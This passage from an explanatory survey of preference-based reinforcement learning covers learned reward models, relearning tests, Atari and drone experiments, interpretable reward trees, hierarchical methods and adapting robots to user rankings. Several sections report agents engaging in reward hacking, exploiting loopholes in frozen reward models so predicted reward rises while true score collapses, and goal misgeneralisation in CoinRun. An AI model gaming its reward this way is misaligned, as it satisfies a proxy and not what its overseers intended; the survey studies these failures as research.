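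Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by keeping the agent close to recorded behaviour. They trained a second network to distinguish recorded steps from the agent's own, and reduced the reward for steps that looked unfamiliar. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. They believe the agent exploited errors in the second network as well, which is plausible because they had trained that network in advance and did not update it. They still expect that some other form of the penalty could work.

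The problem was milder for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again rated the poor policy trained on it above the better one. With 7,140 it rated the two about equally, and with 52,326 it rated the better one higher, although reinforcement learning then failed to find a good policy. Tien and colleagues attribute the milder problem to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs.

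Scratching is harder to recognise from the inputs. The robot has to touch the right spot, move the tool by some minimum distance and not press too hard, all at once. The reward model had every input it needed to detect this, including some from the previous step, but did not learn to do so from 52,326 comparisons. Adding a single input that showed whether the robot had just scratched improved performance dramatically.

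### Training a new agent on the finished reward

In the usual training loop, the reward model and the policy change together. Early comparisons might train a running agent's reward model to score standing above lying down, and later ones might train it to score long strides above short ones. The agent can learn to run well even if no single version of the reward model would have taught it to run from scratch.

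McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by *relearning*. They froze the reward model at the end of training, used it to train a new agent (the *relearner*) from scratch, and measured the relearner's true return. They call the original agent the *sampler* because it produced the clips for comparison.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah and a simulated labeller. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Samplers that trained longer ran better, but their relearners ran worse. Each setting had ten reward models with five relearners each, so the result did not depend on one unlucky run. In one of the longest training runs, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, and few showed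 the stages between bad and good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model had become specialised to good running and gave poor guidance to an agent that was just starting to learn. They found no significant effect of this kind in small grid worlds.

They argue that if a reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward served as a training aid. A policy may be all the user needs. But a developer who later wants to train a larger network or use a better algorithm needs a reward that specifies the task for any learner.

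Relearning can fail for two reasons, though. The relearner may have found behaviour with a high predicted return but a low true one, so the learned reward is high for the wrong behaviour. Or it may have got stuck at a low predicted return, in which case the reward might be correct for finished behaviour but hard to learn from. Comparing the predicted returns of the two agents, as Tien and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases. McKinney and colleagues' explanation for HalfCheetah sounds more like the second case.

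Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward contains the goal either, because the relearner trains in the same environment as the sampler. A reward made of optimal advantages would pass easily but fail once a door jams. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that closely matched the true reward in the small grid world where it was trained. In an altered world, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of 0. The experimenters had trained this model on the true rewards rather than on comparisons, so exact numbers did not prevent the mistake.

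An agent trained with a correct reward can still pursue the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training. Agents could confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Tien and colleagues point out that the true reward is available throughout training in such cases, so a better reward model would not help. The agent would need to train on levels with the coin in other places.

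McKinney and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble of reward models makes relearning more reliable. Their grid world had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and rewarded the agent for being in the inner one. The sampler usually stayed there, so the clips contained little of the outer room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so testing them alone would not have shown the benefit.

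The comparisons barely constrain a network's predictions for places the agent rarely visits, so some are high by accident. Suppose the inner room has a reward of 1 and a single network predicts 3 for a cell in the outer room. An agent that maximises this prediction will go to that cell. If four other networks predict 0 there, the average of all five is 0.6, and an agent that maximises the average stays in the inner room. Averaging works here because each network makes different accidental errors. It would not correct the feeding robot's rule, because every network could learn that rule from the same recordings.

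### Atari games that are hard to explore

In some Atari games, an agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it scores. Random play almost never scores, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie and the comparisons contain hardly any information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations to get past this stage in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They tested nine games, and chose three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) because those games are hard to explore.

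The agent first learned to imitate three to nine recorded games played by an expert. A labeller then compared 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and the reward model and the policy trained together as more comparisons came in. The expert's games stayed in the replay buffer, and an extra loss kept the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of other actions. In one version, the program also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the expert's games and automatically marked the expert's clip as better. The longest runs used 6,800 comparisons, mostly labelled by a program with access to the true score.

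The table gives average scores for the version with automatic labels in the three hard games and in two others where the agent beat the expert.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
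| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero more comparisons did not help. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one recorded game, was enough for a clear improvement. Demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given score, but in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, they held the agent back. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than pure imitation unless the program also used the automatic labels. On the whole, the demonstrations helped by producing behaviour worth comparing. Without them, the agent failed because it did not explore well enough, which is a different problem from learning the wrong reward.

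Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original, although it had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward kept rising while its score collapsed, because it was exploiting loopholes in the reward model, a behavior known as *reward hacking*.

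Part of the cause was timing. Because comparisons of clips do not single out the step that mattered, the reward model can place some of the reward a little before the event that earned it. For example, it might reward an agent for reaching towards a key, and the agent could then collect that reward indefinitely by repeatedly reaching out and drawing back without ever taking the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward usually matched the true score closely across 1,000 steps but less closely across 25, and that agents exploited this in some games.

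The reward models also misjudged the size of rewards, which the order of two clips does not reveal. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this was one reason the agent kept shooting enemies and never learned to surface with the divers it should have rescued.

Persistent reward hacking occurred only when the reward model was frozen. If comparisons continue during training, the agent's exploits soon appear in the clips, the labeller ranks them low, and the reward model changes. Performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but then recovered. The 2017 Pong agents that kept up endless rallies fit this account, because they were trained only on early comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* explains that an improving agent reaches situations that the early clips did not cover. Human error was not the cause, because a program had answered those comparisons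 using the true reward.

Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result from continued comparisons. They repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They only adjusted a reward model already trained on the recordings, whereas Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons over 50 million steps of play. This may explain the difference, though Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary. Continued comparisons seem to be a good defence against exploits, but they can fail.

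Preference labels correct only what the labeller recognises as a fault. When contractors replaced the program that labelled clips in the Atari study, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people gave lower rankings to clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and this trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

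The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, but these mistakes did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the larger problem was that people had ranked the clips by partial progress, which accompanies good play. A reward model that fits such rankings perfectly will still reward the wrong thing. Rewarding partial progress had helped in Enduro in 2017, so its effect depends on the game.

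### Rewards that people can read

If people could see what a reward model rewards, they might notice mistakes before using it to train an agent. Tien and colleagues found the bonus for joint speed by calculating how much their networks' predicted reward changes with each input. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaces the network with a decision tree that people can read directly. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, to assign the current step to one of a small number of regions, each with a fixed reward.

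To fit the tree, their algorithm first finds a score for each trajectory that agrees with the comparisons, and spreads it evenly over the steps. The reward for a region is the average share of the steps inside it. Suppose a good trajectory of ten steps has a score of 10 and a bad one has a score of 0, so each step has a share of 1 in the good trajectory and 0 in the bad one. A region that only the good trajectory enters gets a reward of 1, whether it contains the goal or just the corridor that leads there. The algorithm adds questions to the tree that make the shares within each region more alike, then removes questions that improve accuracy too little to justify the extra complexity.

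Bewley and Lecue collected about 600 comparisons of existing recordings from 62 people for each of four simulated tasks. Agents trained with the resulting reward trees learned to balance a pendulum and land a spacecraft, but failed in a maze and at driving a car to a goal. In the maze, the agent was supposed to reach food near the top. Most recorded agents that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the tree rewarded the whole upper third, and the new agent stopped before reaching the food.

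The tree for the car correctly gave its highest reward close to the goal. Further down, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow strip around its starting line, and within the strip it gave some reward for facing away from the goal. In the recordings the car always started facing right, so it mostly reached goals that lay straight ahead and rarely had to leave the strip. An agent trained on this reward sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes stayed in the strip. The reason can be read from the tree, whereas with a neural network it would have to be guessed from the car's behaviour.

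Bewley and Lecue blame the unbalanced recordings. But when a program, rather than people, compared the same recordings, agents learned to drive the car as well as the policy that produced the recordings, and did only slightly worse in the maze. So the way people answered must have contributed too.

Reading a tree works when the inputs are few and have names, such as distance and speed. The trees in these experiments had fewer than 20 regions. A reader would learn very little from a tree that split on single pixels of a video game. A tree can only show which rule the reward follows, so someone still has to recognise that the rule is wrong and change the data.

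In a further experiment, one person compared clips while the agent was learning. At first the algorithm stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes. In the maze, the highest reward covered an area larger than the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short of it. The spacecraft's tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The rewarded area in the maze shrank to fit inside the food, and the spacecraft's tree now penalised descending too fast. Both agents performed almost as well as the policies trained on the true reward, although each result comes from a single person's answers.

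## Does the method teach low-level control better than high-level goals?

The best-known successes of preference-based reinforcement learning are movements, such as backflips and running gaits, while its failures include mazes and games that need a long series of correct moves. Rankings may teach an agent how to move but not what to achieve, though the two kinds of task usually differ in other ways that could also explain the results. A gait repeats every second or so, so a short clip shows all of it, and a clumsy version can improve gradually. Fetching a cup from another room takes minutes, so most of the task falls outside a short clip, and an agent that moves at random will never do it.

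A fair test would use the same robot and algorithm with two sets of comparisons. People would prefer clips in which the robot lifts its knees in one set, and clips in which it reaches a mark on the floor in the other. If the mark were one step away, a two-second clip could show either behavior, and random movement would produce examples of both. The experimenters could then move the mark further away, hide it from the camera or put it behind a door, and see which change made learning fail. The main experiments so far change several of these things at once, so they give only indirect evidence.

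### Backflips, traffic and Q*bert

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reports teaching three behaviours that had no ready-made reward function, using comparisons made by the researchers themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. With about 1,300, a car in the driving game Enduro learned to stay almost exactly level with other moving cars for much of an episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

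Keeping level with traffic is more like a goal than a movement, because the right action depends on what the other cars do. People could still teach it with 1.7-second clips, since any moment of the game shows whether the car is level, which makes this kind of goal no harder to rank than a gait.

In the other tasks, contractors gave the answers. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before they started, and their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and judge only events they saw in the clip. The instructions also listed which events mattered. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing a block's colour was good, and jumping off the side or running into an enemy was very bad. For the walker, contractors were told to look first at movement to the right and to use the height of its body to decide near-ties. Someone who understood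 the task had therefore already broken the goal into events short enough to fit in a clip, so the Atari results are weaker evidence that rankings alone can convey a long-term goal.

Even so, the agent trained on human answers in Q\*bert never got past the first level. The paper suggests that short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to evaluate, and its other results support this explanation. When a program that knew the true score compared equally short clips, the agent learned slowly but eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the clips' length alone cannot have prevented it from learning. The program could use the points directly, while the human contractors had to follow the action with the score blacked out.

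People may also be unable to teach aspects of low-level control that they can't see, such as the joint torques that the 2017 experimenters left out of the robots' rewards. Ranking videos cannot teach a robot to reduce the strain on its motors unless that strain shows in how it moves. A designer who cares about energy or wear has to add that part of the reward by hand.

### Teaching a drone to fly loops

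In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) report the most demanding recent test of low-level control. They trained a small four-rotor drone to fly *powerloops*, which are continuous loops around a vertical circle. For comparison, they also wrote a reward by hand. It increases with speed along the circle, decreases with distance from the circle's plane, and includes a small penalty for rapid changes in the commands.

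Their method, REC, trains five reward networks and uses the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. If m₁ and m₂ are the average predicted returns of two clips, and s₁ and s₂ are the uncertainties in those returns, then

P(1 ≻ 2) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a noise level that differs from pair to pair. Suppose the first clip leads by 1. With an uncertainty of 0.5 for each clip, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip 92% of the time, and with an uncertainty of 2, only 64% of the time. If the person prefers the second clip after all, the loss is 2.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. A surprising answer to a doubtful question therefore costs less.

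REC also rewards the agent for going where the networks disagree. At each step, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the disagreement, then adds the number's absolute value to the reward. This bonus averages about 0.8 times the disagreement. Before each refit, the program resets the network that predicted the newest answers worst.

Merk and colleagues first had a program answer 1,000 comparisons using the hand-written reward. REC's best policies scored 382 on average, compared with 432 for training directly on that reward and 239 for a simpler preference method. Each average comes from three runs, which varied widely. Many agents never got beyond an initial half-flip, so exploration can be the main difficulty even when the task is pure movement and the labeller makes no mistakes.

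Merk and colleagues credit the new probability formula and the exploration bonus with the largest gains, but their drone results don't really support this. Adding the bonus lowered the average from 281 to 154, and adding the resets then raised it to 382. With only three runs per version, it is hard to tell which part helped.

One person then replaced the program and judged 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips, giving a usable answer for 1,000 and marking the rest as impossible to tell. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator had designed the hand-written reward, but apart from ties, their choices matched it in only 561 of 924 cases (60.7%).

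Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities that observers care about, such as smoothness, timing and visual impression. This is plausible, but the figure may exaggerate the problem. The program chose a large share of the pairs because the reward networks disagreed about them, so close calls were probably over-represented. The study doesn't report whether the annotator would give the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency. The formula also counts rapid changes in the commands, which a viewer cannot see.

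All the policies went from the simulator to a real 220-gram drone without further training. Those trained on the hand-written reward, on the program's answers and on the person's answers all flew continuous loops, so the flights show that the policies transfer but not which method is best. The annotator chose which saved version of the human-trained powerloop policy to fly. With the same settings, REC also learned a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone. This is good evidence that rankings can teach difficult control on a real machine, although the study used a single annotator for the powerloop and had no long-term task for comparison. Merk and colleagues add that viewers can judge the shape of a flight path but not energy use or rates of rotation, and that their judgement depends on the camera's position.

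### One answer for 2,500 steps

Credit assignment is harder in a long task because each answer covers more steps. Suppose picking up a key is worth 1 to the person, and every other step adds a random amount to the return, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person always prefers the higher return.

If one of two 25-step clips shows the key, the other steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × √50 = 0.7, and the clip with the key wins 92% of the time. With 2,500-step trajectories, the noise grows to about 0.1 × √5,000 = 7, and the trajectory with the key wins only 56% of the time. Distinguishing the key's effect from chance by two standard errors takes about 6 comparisons with the clips and about 320 with the trajectories.

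Most short clips don't show the key. A random 25-step clip from a successful 2,500-step trajectory has about a 1 in 100 chance of including the pick-up, so getting 6 useful comparisons takes about 600 questions. Short clips no longer reduce the number of questions, but they still reduce viewing time. At 15 steps per second, as in the 2017 Atari experiments, the person watches for about half an hour instead of 30 hours.

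This calculation assumes that the person knows the key is valuable. Someone who sees no value in a key until it opens a door will call the short clips a tie. Someone who knows the game can judge picking up the key by what it makes possible, much as people seemed to judge decisions in the delivery game. That person has already connected the key to the open door, so the algorithm doesn't have to. The length of a task therefore matters less when people can recognise progress from a short clip.

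Comparing trajectories doesn't help, though, if the agent never picks up the key. The 2018 Atari study used demonstrations to give people some successful behaviour to compare.

### Comparing plans instead of movements

Dividing the problem between two policies also shortens it. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a higher-level policy sets a subgoal, such as a position for a robot's hand, and a lower-level policy has a fixed number of steps to reach it. With a new subgoal every 50 steps, a trajectory of 2,500 steps contains only 50 higher-level decisions, and the algorithm has to divide the credit from a comparison among those 50.

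The two levels can interfere with each other while they learn. If the higher level sends a robot to a doorway early in training and the lower level stumbles on the way, the stored experience still marks the doorway as a poor choice after the robot has learned to walk. The higher level may also set subgoals that the lower level cannot reach. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first problem by learning a reward for the higher level from comparisons of subgoal sequences and using it to relabel stored experience, as PEBBLE does. For the second, it adds a term that favours subgoals that are reachable by the lower level's own estimate.

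Singh and colleagues considered it impractical to collect enough human answers, so a program compared all the trajectories instead, using the environment's test of success. A trajectory loses a point at the end of each subgoal period unless the robot is within a set distance of the final goal. If the robot is within that distance for the last 10 of 50 periods in one trajectory and the last 3 in another, the trajectories score −40 and −47, and the program ranks the first higher.

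Early in training, neither trajectory reaches the goal, so both score −50 and the comparison can't separate them. PIPER also compares the same trajectories as if the robot had been aiming for a different goal. If the robot was meant to reach the door but ended up by the window, PIPER can treat the window as the goal, and the two trajectories then score differently. With these additions, PIPER succeeded more than half the time on difficult simulated robot tasks where most other methods made no significant progress.

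Its successor, DIPPER, trains the higher-level policy directly on the comparisons. Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, give each trajectory the score

score = Σ (β ln π(g_t | s_t) + λ × shortfall(s_t, g_t))

Here π(g_t | s_t) is the probability that the higher level sets subgoal g_t in state s_t, and the shortfall measures how much worse the current lower level is than an ideal one at reaching that subgoal. The difference between two scores replaces the difference between two returns in the Bradley–Terry formula.

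A shortfall raises a trajectory's score, and training pushes hardest when the preferred trajectory's score is too low, so a preferred trajectory with a large shortfall gets less of a push. Suppose β and λ are both 1 and the policy finds two sequences of subgoals equally likely. If the lower level can manage both, the strength of the push towards the preferred one is 0.5. If the preferred one has a total shortfall of 2, the strength falls to 0.12. If λ is too high, however, the higher level keeps choosing trivial subgoals and never reaches the final goal.

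DIPPER performed best on three simulated robot-arm tasks, including one where the arm has to open a microwave and then turn a gas knob, with a reward only at the end. Every method received one human demonstration for these tasks. In an easier maze, three other hierarchical methods did better.

DIPPER also did much better than a single-policy version of direct preference optimisation. This comes fairly close to the test proposed at the start, since both methods learn from comparisons on the same tasks and the main difference is the hierarchy. It suggests that comparisons can work for long tasks if each one covers few enough decisions. However, a hierarchy also changes exploration, because a robot that heads for one place after another sees more of its surroundings than a robot that varies single motor commands. Singh and colleagues credit both effects, but their experiment cannot separate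 them.

They also argue that the comparisons make learning stable because the labels don't change as the lower level improves. A label does stay fixed once the program has assigned it, but it is based on where the robot ended up, which depended on how well the lower level worked at that moment. If the robot stumbled on the way to the right doorway, the program labels a good plan as the worse one. A person who looked at the subgoals themselves could still recognise the plan as good. These experiments don't show whether people would judge such sequences reliably, and they used goals that a program could already test for.

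### Robots that take instructions

If a person can tell the robot what to do, comparisons don't have to convey the goal. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In a hierarchical version, one part of the model turns a broad instruction, such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line", into a smaller one, such as to move the green circle near the green star. A second part carries out the smaller instruction.

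*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to make the smaller instructions match what the robot does. The system produces several pairs of an instruction and a movement for the same situation. A separate network, trained on recordings with human-written captions, scores how well each instruction fits the image and the movement. The highest-scoring pair is treated as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and a method related to direct preference optimisation uses them to train the part of the model that writes the instructions. Wulff and colleagues report movements about as good as those from ordinary supervised training.

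This approach uses comparisons at the higher level of a hierarchy, but they concern whether the robot does what it announces more than whether it succeeds at the task. A robot that announces it will push a block out of the line, and then does so, can score as well as one that completes the line. The people involved wrote captions and did not rank anything.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) came closer to teaching a goal with *Robometer*, a reward model that takes a written instruction and a video. After each frame, it estimates how much progress the robot has made on the task and whether it has finished. It builds on a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters and was trained on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and recordings of failed attempts.

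For a successful recording, the program can assume steady progress and label a frame halfway through as 50% complete. This doesn't work for a failure, where the robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. The program therefore also trains Robometer to predict which of two trajectories better fulfils the instruction. It creates the training pairs without human comparisons, by matching a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one, a video of the right task with a video of a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. Every video has eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

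All of these comparisons concern what the robot achieved, and none distinguishes a gentle movement from a rough one that leaves the cup in the same place. Robometer therefore learns to recognise high-level goals but gets hardly any information about style, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

Liang and colleagues used Robometer's reward to improve a pretrained robot policy on a real arm. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward, an earlier reward model. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt too early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

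With 20 test attempts at each task, the drop from 85% to 70% is the difference between 17 successes and 14, which is too small to attribute confidently to the second task being longer. The longer task was also, in effect, two short ones. A vision-language model split the instruction into stages, and the robot started the next stage when Robometer estimated that the current one had succeeded.

### What the comparisons contribute, and what the robot already knows

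Robometer's experiments also show how much of its performance comes from comparisons and how much from earlier training. The table gives results for robots and scenes outside the training data. The middle column measures how closely predicted progress tracks elapsed time in a successful video. The last column gives the share of pairs of attempts that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

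| Version of the reward model | Progress within a successful video | Ranking of different attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| The same, without the pretrained backbone | 0.51 | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, 0.31 means the model orders 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. Comparisons hardly affected how the model followed a successful attempt, but they greatly improved its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. Reinforcement learning needs this ability because an agent in training produces many bad attempts.

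Without the pretrained backbone, the ranking was no better than chance, even with the full set of training data. Liang and colleagues conclude that a large pretrained model is essential. The replacement network was also much smaller, at 500 million parameters, so part of the drop in performance may be due to size. But a model probably needs a rough representation of cups and drawers before comparisons can teach it what counts as putting a cup in a drawer. The 2017 reward models started with no such representations and learned everything from a few thousand answers.

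Pretraining also made exploration easier on the real arm. The policy succeeded in one attempt out of five before reinforcement learning began, so training had some successes to reward from the start. An agent that begins a long task with random movements may never succeed.

Visible progress and successful examples explain these results better than a general rule that rankings suit movement better than goals. People can teach a car to keep level with traffic because they can see in each clip whether it does, but they can't teach a robot to use less torque because torque isn't visible. The drone's difficulties with its first loop were more like those of a hard maze than those of a steady walk. Long tasks are at a disadvantage because a single answer covers more steps, but much of this disadvantage can go away if people recognise progress or the policy works through subgoals.

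The successes with goals nevertheless depend on someone stating the goal in another form. The 2017 contractors had a list of good and bad events, PIPER and DIPPER used a test of distance to the target, and Robometer is given a written instruction. Human rankings have taught movements for which no such statement existed, including the backflip and the drone's figure of eight. The corresponding test for a goal would be a task with many steps whose success a person can recognise but not describe, such as arranging a room so that it feels right to them.

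## Can a user change an existing agent's behaviour by ranking?

Most of the experiments so far trained an agent from scratch. Someone who already has a robot arm that hands over cups usually wants a smaller change, such as a slower approach or more room around their hand. Ranking is practical for this only if a few rankings are enough and the person soon sees a difference. The arm must still hand over the cup and stay within any existing safety limits, and the person should be able to undo the change.

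### Treating taste as a few weights

The cheapest method leaves the robot's skills alone and learns only which of its existing behaviours a person likes. It describes each trajectory by a few numbers, or *features*. For the arm, these could be its speed and the distance it keeps from the person. The person's taste is a weight on each feature:

score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance

The program doesn't know the weights, so it assigns a probability to each possible pair of weights and updates these probabilities after every ranking with Bayes' rule:

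new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability of the ranking if w is right

The Plackett–Luce model supplies the last factor.

Suppose the program starts with three possible tastes, which it treats as equally likely. It shows the person three handovers: a fast, close one (speed 2, distance 0), a medium one (speed 1, distance 1) and a slow, distant one (speed 0, distance 2). The person ranks the slow one first, the medium one second and the fast one last.

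| Taste | Weights on speed and distance | Scores of fast, medium, slow | Probability of this ranking | New probability of this taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 1 and 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 3.6% |
| Distance only | 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.49 | 71.8% |
| Both equally | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.17 | 24.6% |

A second ranking in the same order would raise the probability of "distance only" to 89%. The program can then choose the handover with the highest expected score from those the arm can already perform. This takes no retraining, and resetting the probabilities undoes the change.

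However, a weighted sum can't express every preference. As with the walker's balanced gait earlier, no weights can make the medium handover the sole favourite. Someone who likes a moderate speed needs another feature, such as the difference from that speed. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a weighted sum reasonable because the features can be as complex as necessary. That is true, but the choice of features then determines what people can ask for.

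### Showing people that the robot is improving

The program also has to choose which trajectories to show. One option is to maximise information gain, which favours trajectories that the current estimate scores equally but whose features differ a lot. Once the program's estimate is that a person almost certainly cares only about distance, the program will show handovers at the same distance but very different speeds. The answers make the estimate more precise, but the handovers may not be at a distance the person likes. Dennler and colleagues point out that this can make people think the robot isn't learning.

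Another option is *CMA-ES*, a search method that needs only rankings. It draws random points in feature space around the current average, moves the average towards the points that people rank highly, and widens the search in promising directions. The trajectories improve, but they are often so similar that people struggle to rank them.

Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many points in the same way, sorts them into a few clusters and shows the person the trajectory at the centre of each. The options are therefore easy to tell apart and improve from one ranking to the next.

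They first tested the three methods on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four trajectories 30 times. With four features, information gain estimated the users' weights most accurately. Its estimates had an average alignment of 0.93 with the true weights, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, with an alignment of 0.52 compared with 0.37 for information gain. It also took about 5 milliseconds to choose a question, while information gain took 6 seconds. In every case, CMA-ES-IG showed users better trajectories while it learned their weights.

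Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used all three methods on two real robots. They taught an arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness or anger. For each question, they ranked three trajectories. The first two columns below give average ratings from 0 to 8. The last gives each method's average place in a final ranking, where 2 is best and 0 is worst.

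| Method | The robot adapted to me | Easy to use | Place in final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| CMA-ES | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Information gain | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

People clearly preferred answering CMA-ES-IG's questions. The study can't show that it learned their tastes more accurately, because nobody knew their true weights. In simulations with four features, the same number as in the handover task, information gain was slightly more accurate. People may therefore have preferred a method that learned no more about them, because they could see it working.

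The robots in this study could hardly lose the ability to do their tasks, because the method relies on a ready-made collection of behaviours that accomplish them. Dennler and colleagues name this reliance as the method's main limitation, since such collections take a lot of resources to build. If no trajectory in the collection suits a person, ranking won't produce one.

Exoskeletons that support a wearer's legs during walking are an obvious use for this kind of adjustment. Dennler and colleagues cite earlier work that used CMA-ES to fit an exoskeleton's assistance to individual wearers by minimising the energy they spent. That search didn't need the wearer's opinion, because instruments can measure energy use. Comfort is harder to measure, so a ranking by the wearer may be the best information available.

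### How a new preference can erase the old task

The agent has to learn any behaviour outside the collection. A straightforward way to teach it is to continue training the agent's original reward model on the new user's comparisons, then retrain the policy. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found in *FLoRA* that this can make the agent unable to do its original task, a problem they call *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

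In one example, a simulated robot arm can already close a drawer, and a user wants it to do so from the right. A program supplied 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right over closing it from the left. After training on these, the reward model gave a high reward only to a narrow set of states and actions. An agent trained with this reward model learned to avoid the left side, but it could push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer.

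The drawer closes in both clips of each comparison, so the new answers contain no evidence that closing it is good. The reward model learned that from earlier comparisons, but the same weights produce both rewards, so a change that raises the reward on the right can also change the reward for touching the handle. Nothing in the new data corrects this. Nearly all the answers also agree, so training can keep lowering the loss by strengthening the preference for the right side.

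FLoRA's remedy is to freeze the original reward model and train a small correction to it. Each layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The method adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = W x + B A x

The main layers here have 256 inputs and 256 outputs, so W contains 65,536 weights. A condenses the input to 16 numbers and B expands these back to 256, so together they contain 8,192 weights, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so the corrected reward initially equals the original.

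Removing A and B restores the original reward model, so the change to the reward is easy to undo. The policy stays changed, so a user who wants the old behaviour back also needs a saved copy of the old policy. The correction can still cause forgetting, because its output is added to the original model's output and may outweigh it. Also, 200 answers are still few for fitting 8,192 parameters.

Marta and colleagues report that the method raised a combined score for task and style by an average of 19% over the alternatives. These included ordinary fine-tuning and a version that mixed the original comparisons with the new ones, which requires having kept the original comparisons. A combined score can hide worse task performance when style improves, but they also report task success rates separately, which addresses this.

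They also claim that adaptation often needs fewer than 100 human preferences, but in the simulations a program gave the answers, about 10% of which were wrong. A program also gave the answers in the tests on the two real robots, a four-legged one that learned to follow a person on one particular side and an arm that learned to close a drawer slowly. The researchers say it made no difference when they answered the questions themselves. This is encouraging for simple preferences like these, which a program can measure exactly.

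### Changing the input instead of the network

An alternative is to freeze the whole agent and adjust only one of its inputs. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *diffusion planner*, a network that generates trajectories by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The planner learns to reproduce a large set of recorded trajectories, without any rewards. During training, it receives an *embedding* of each recording, 16 numbers that summarise it. Similar recordings get similar embeddings.

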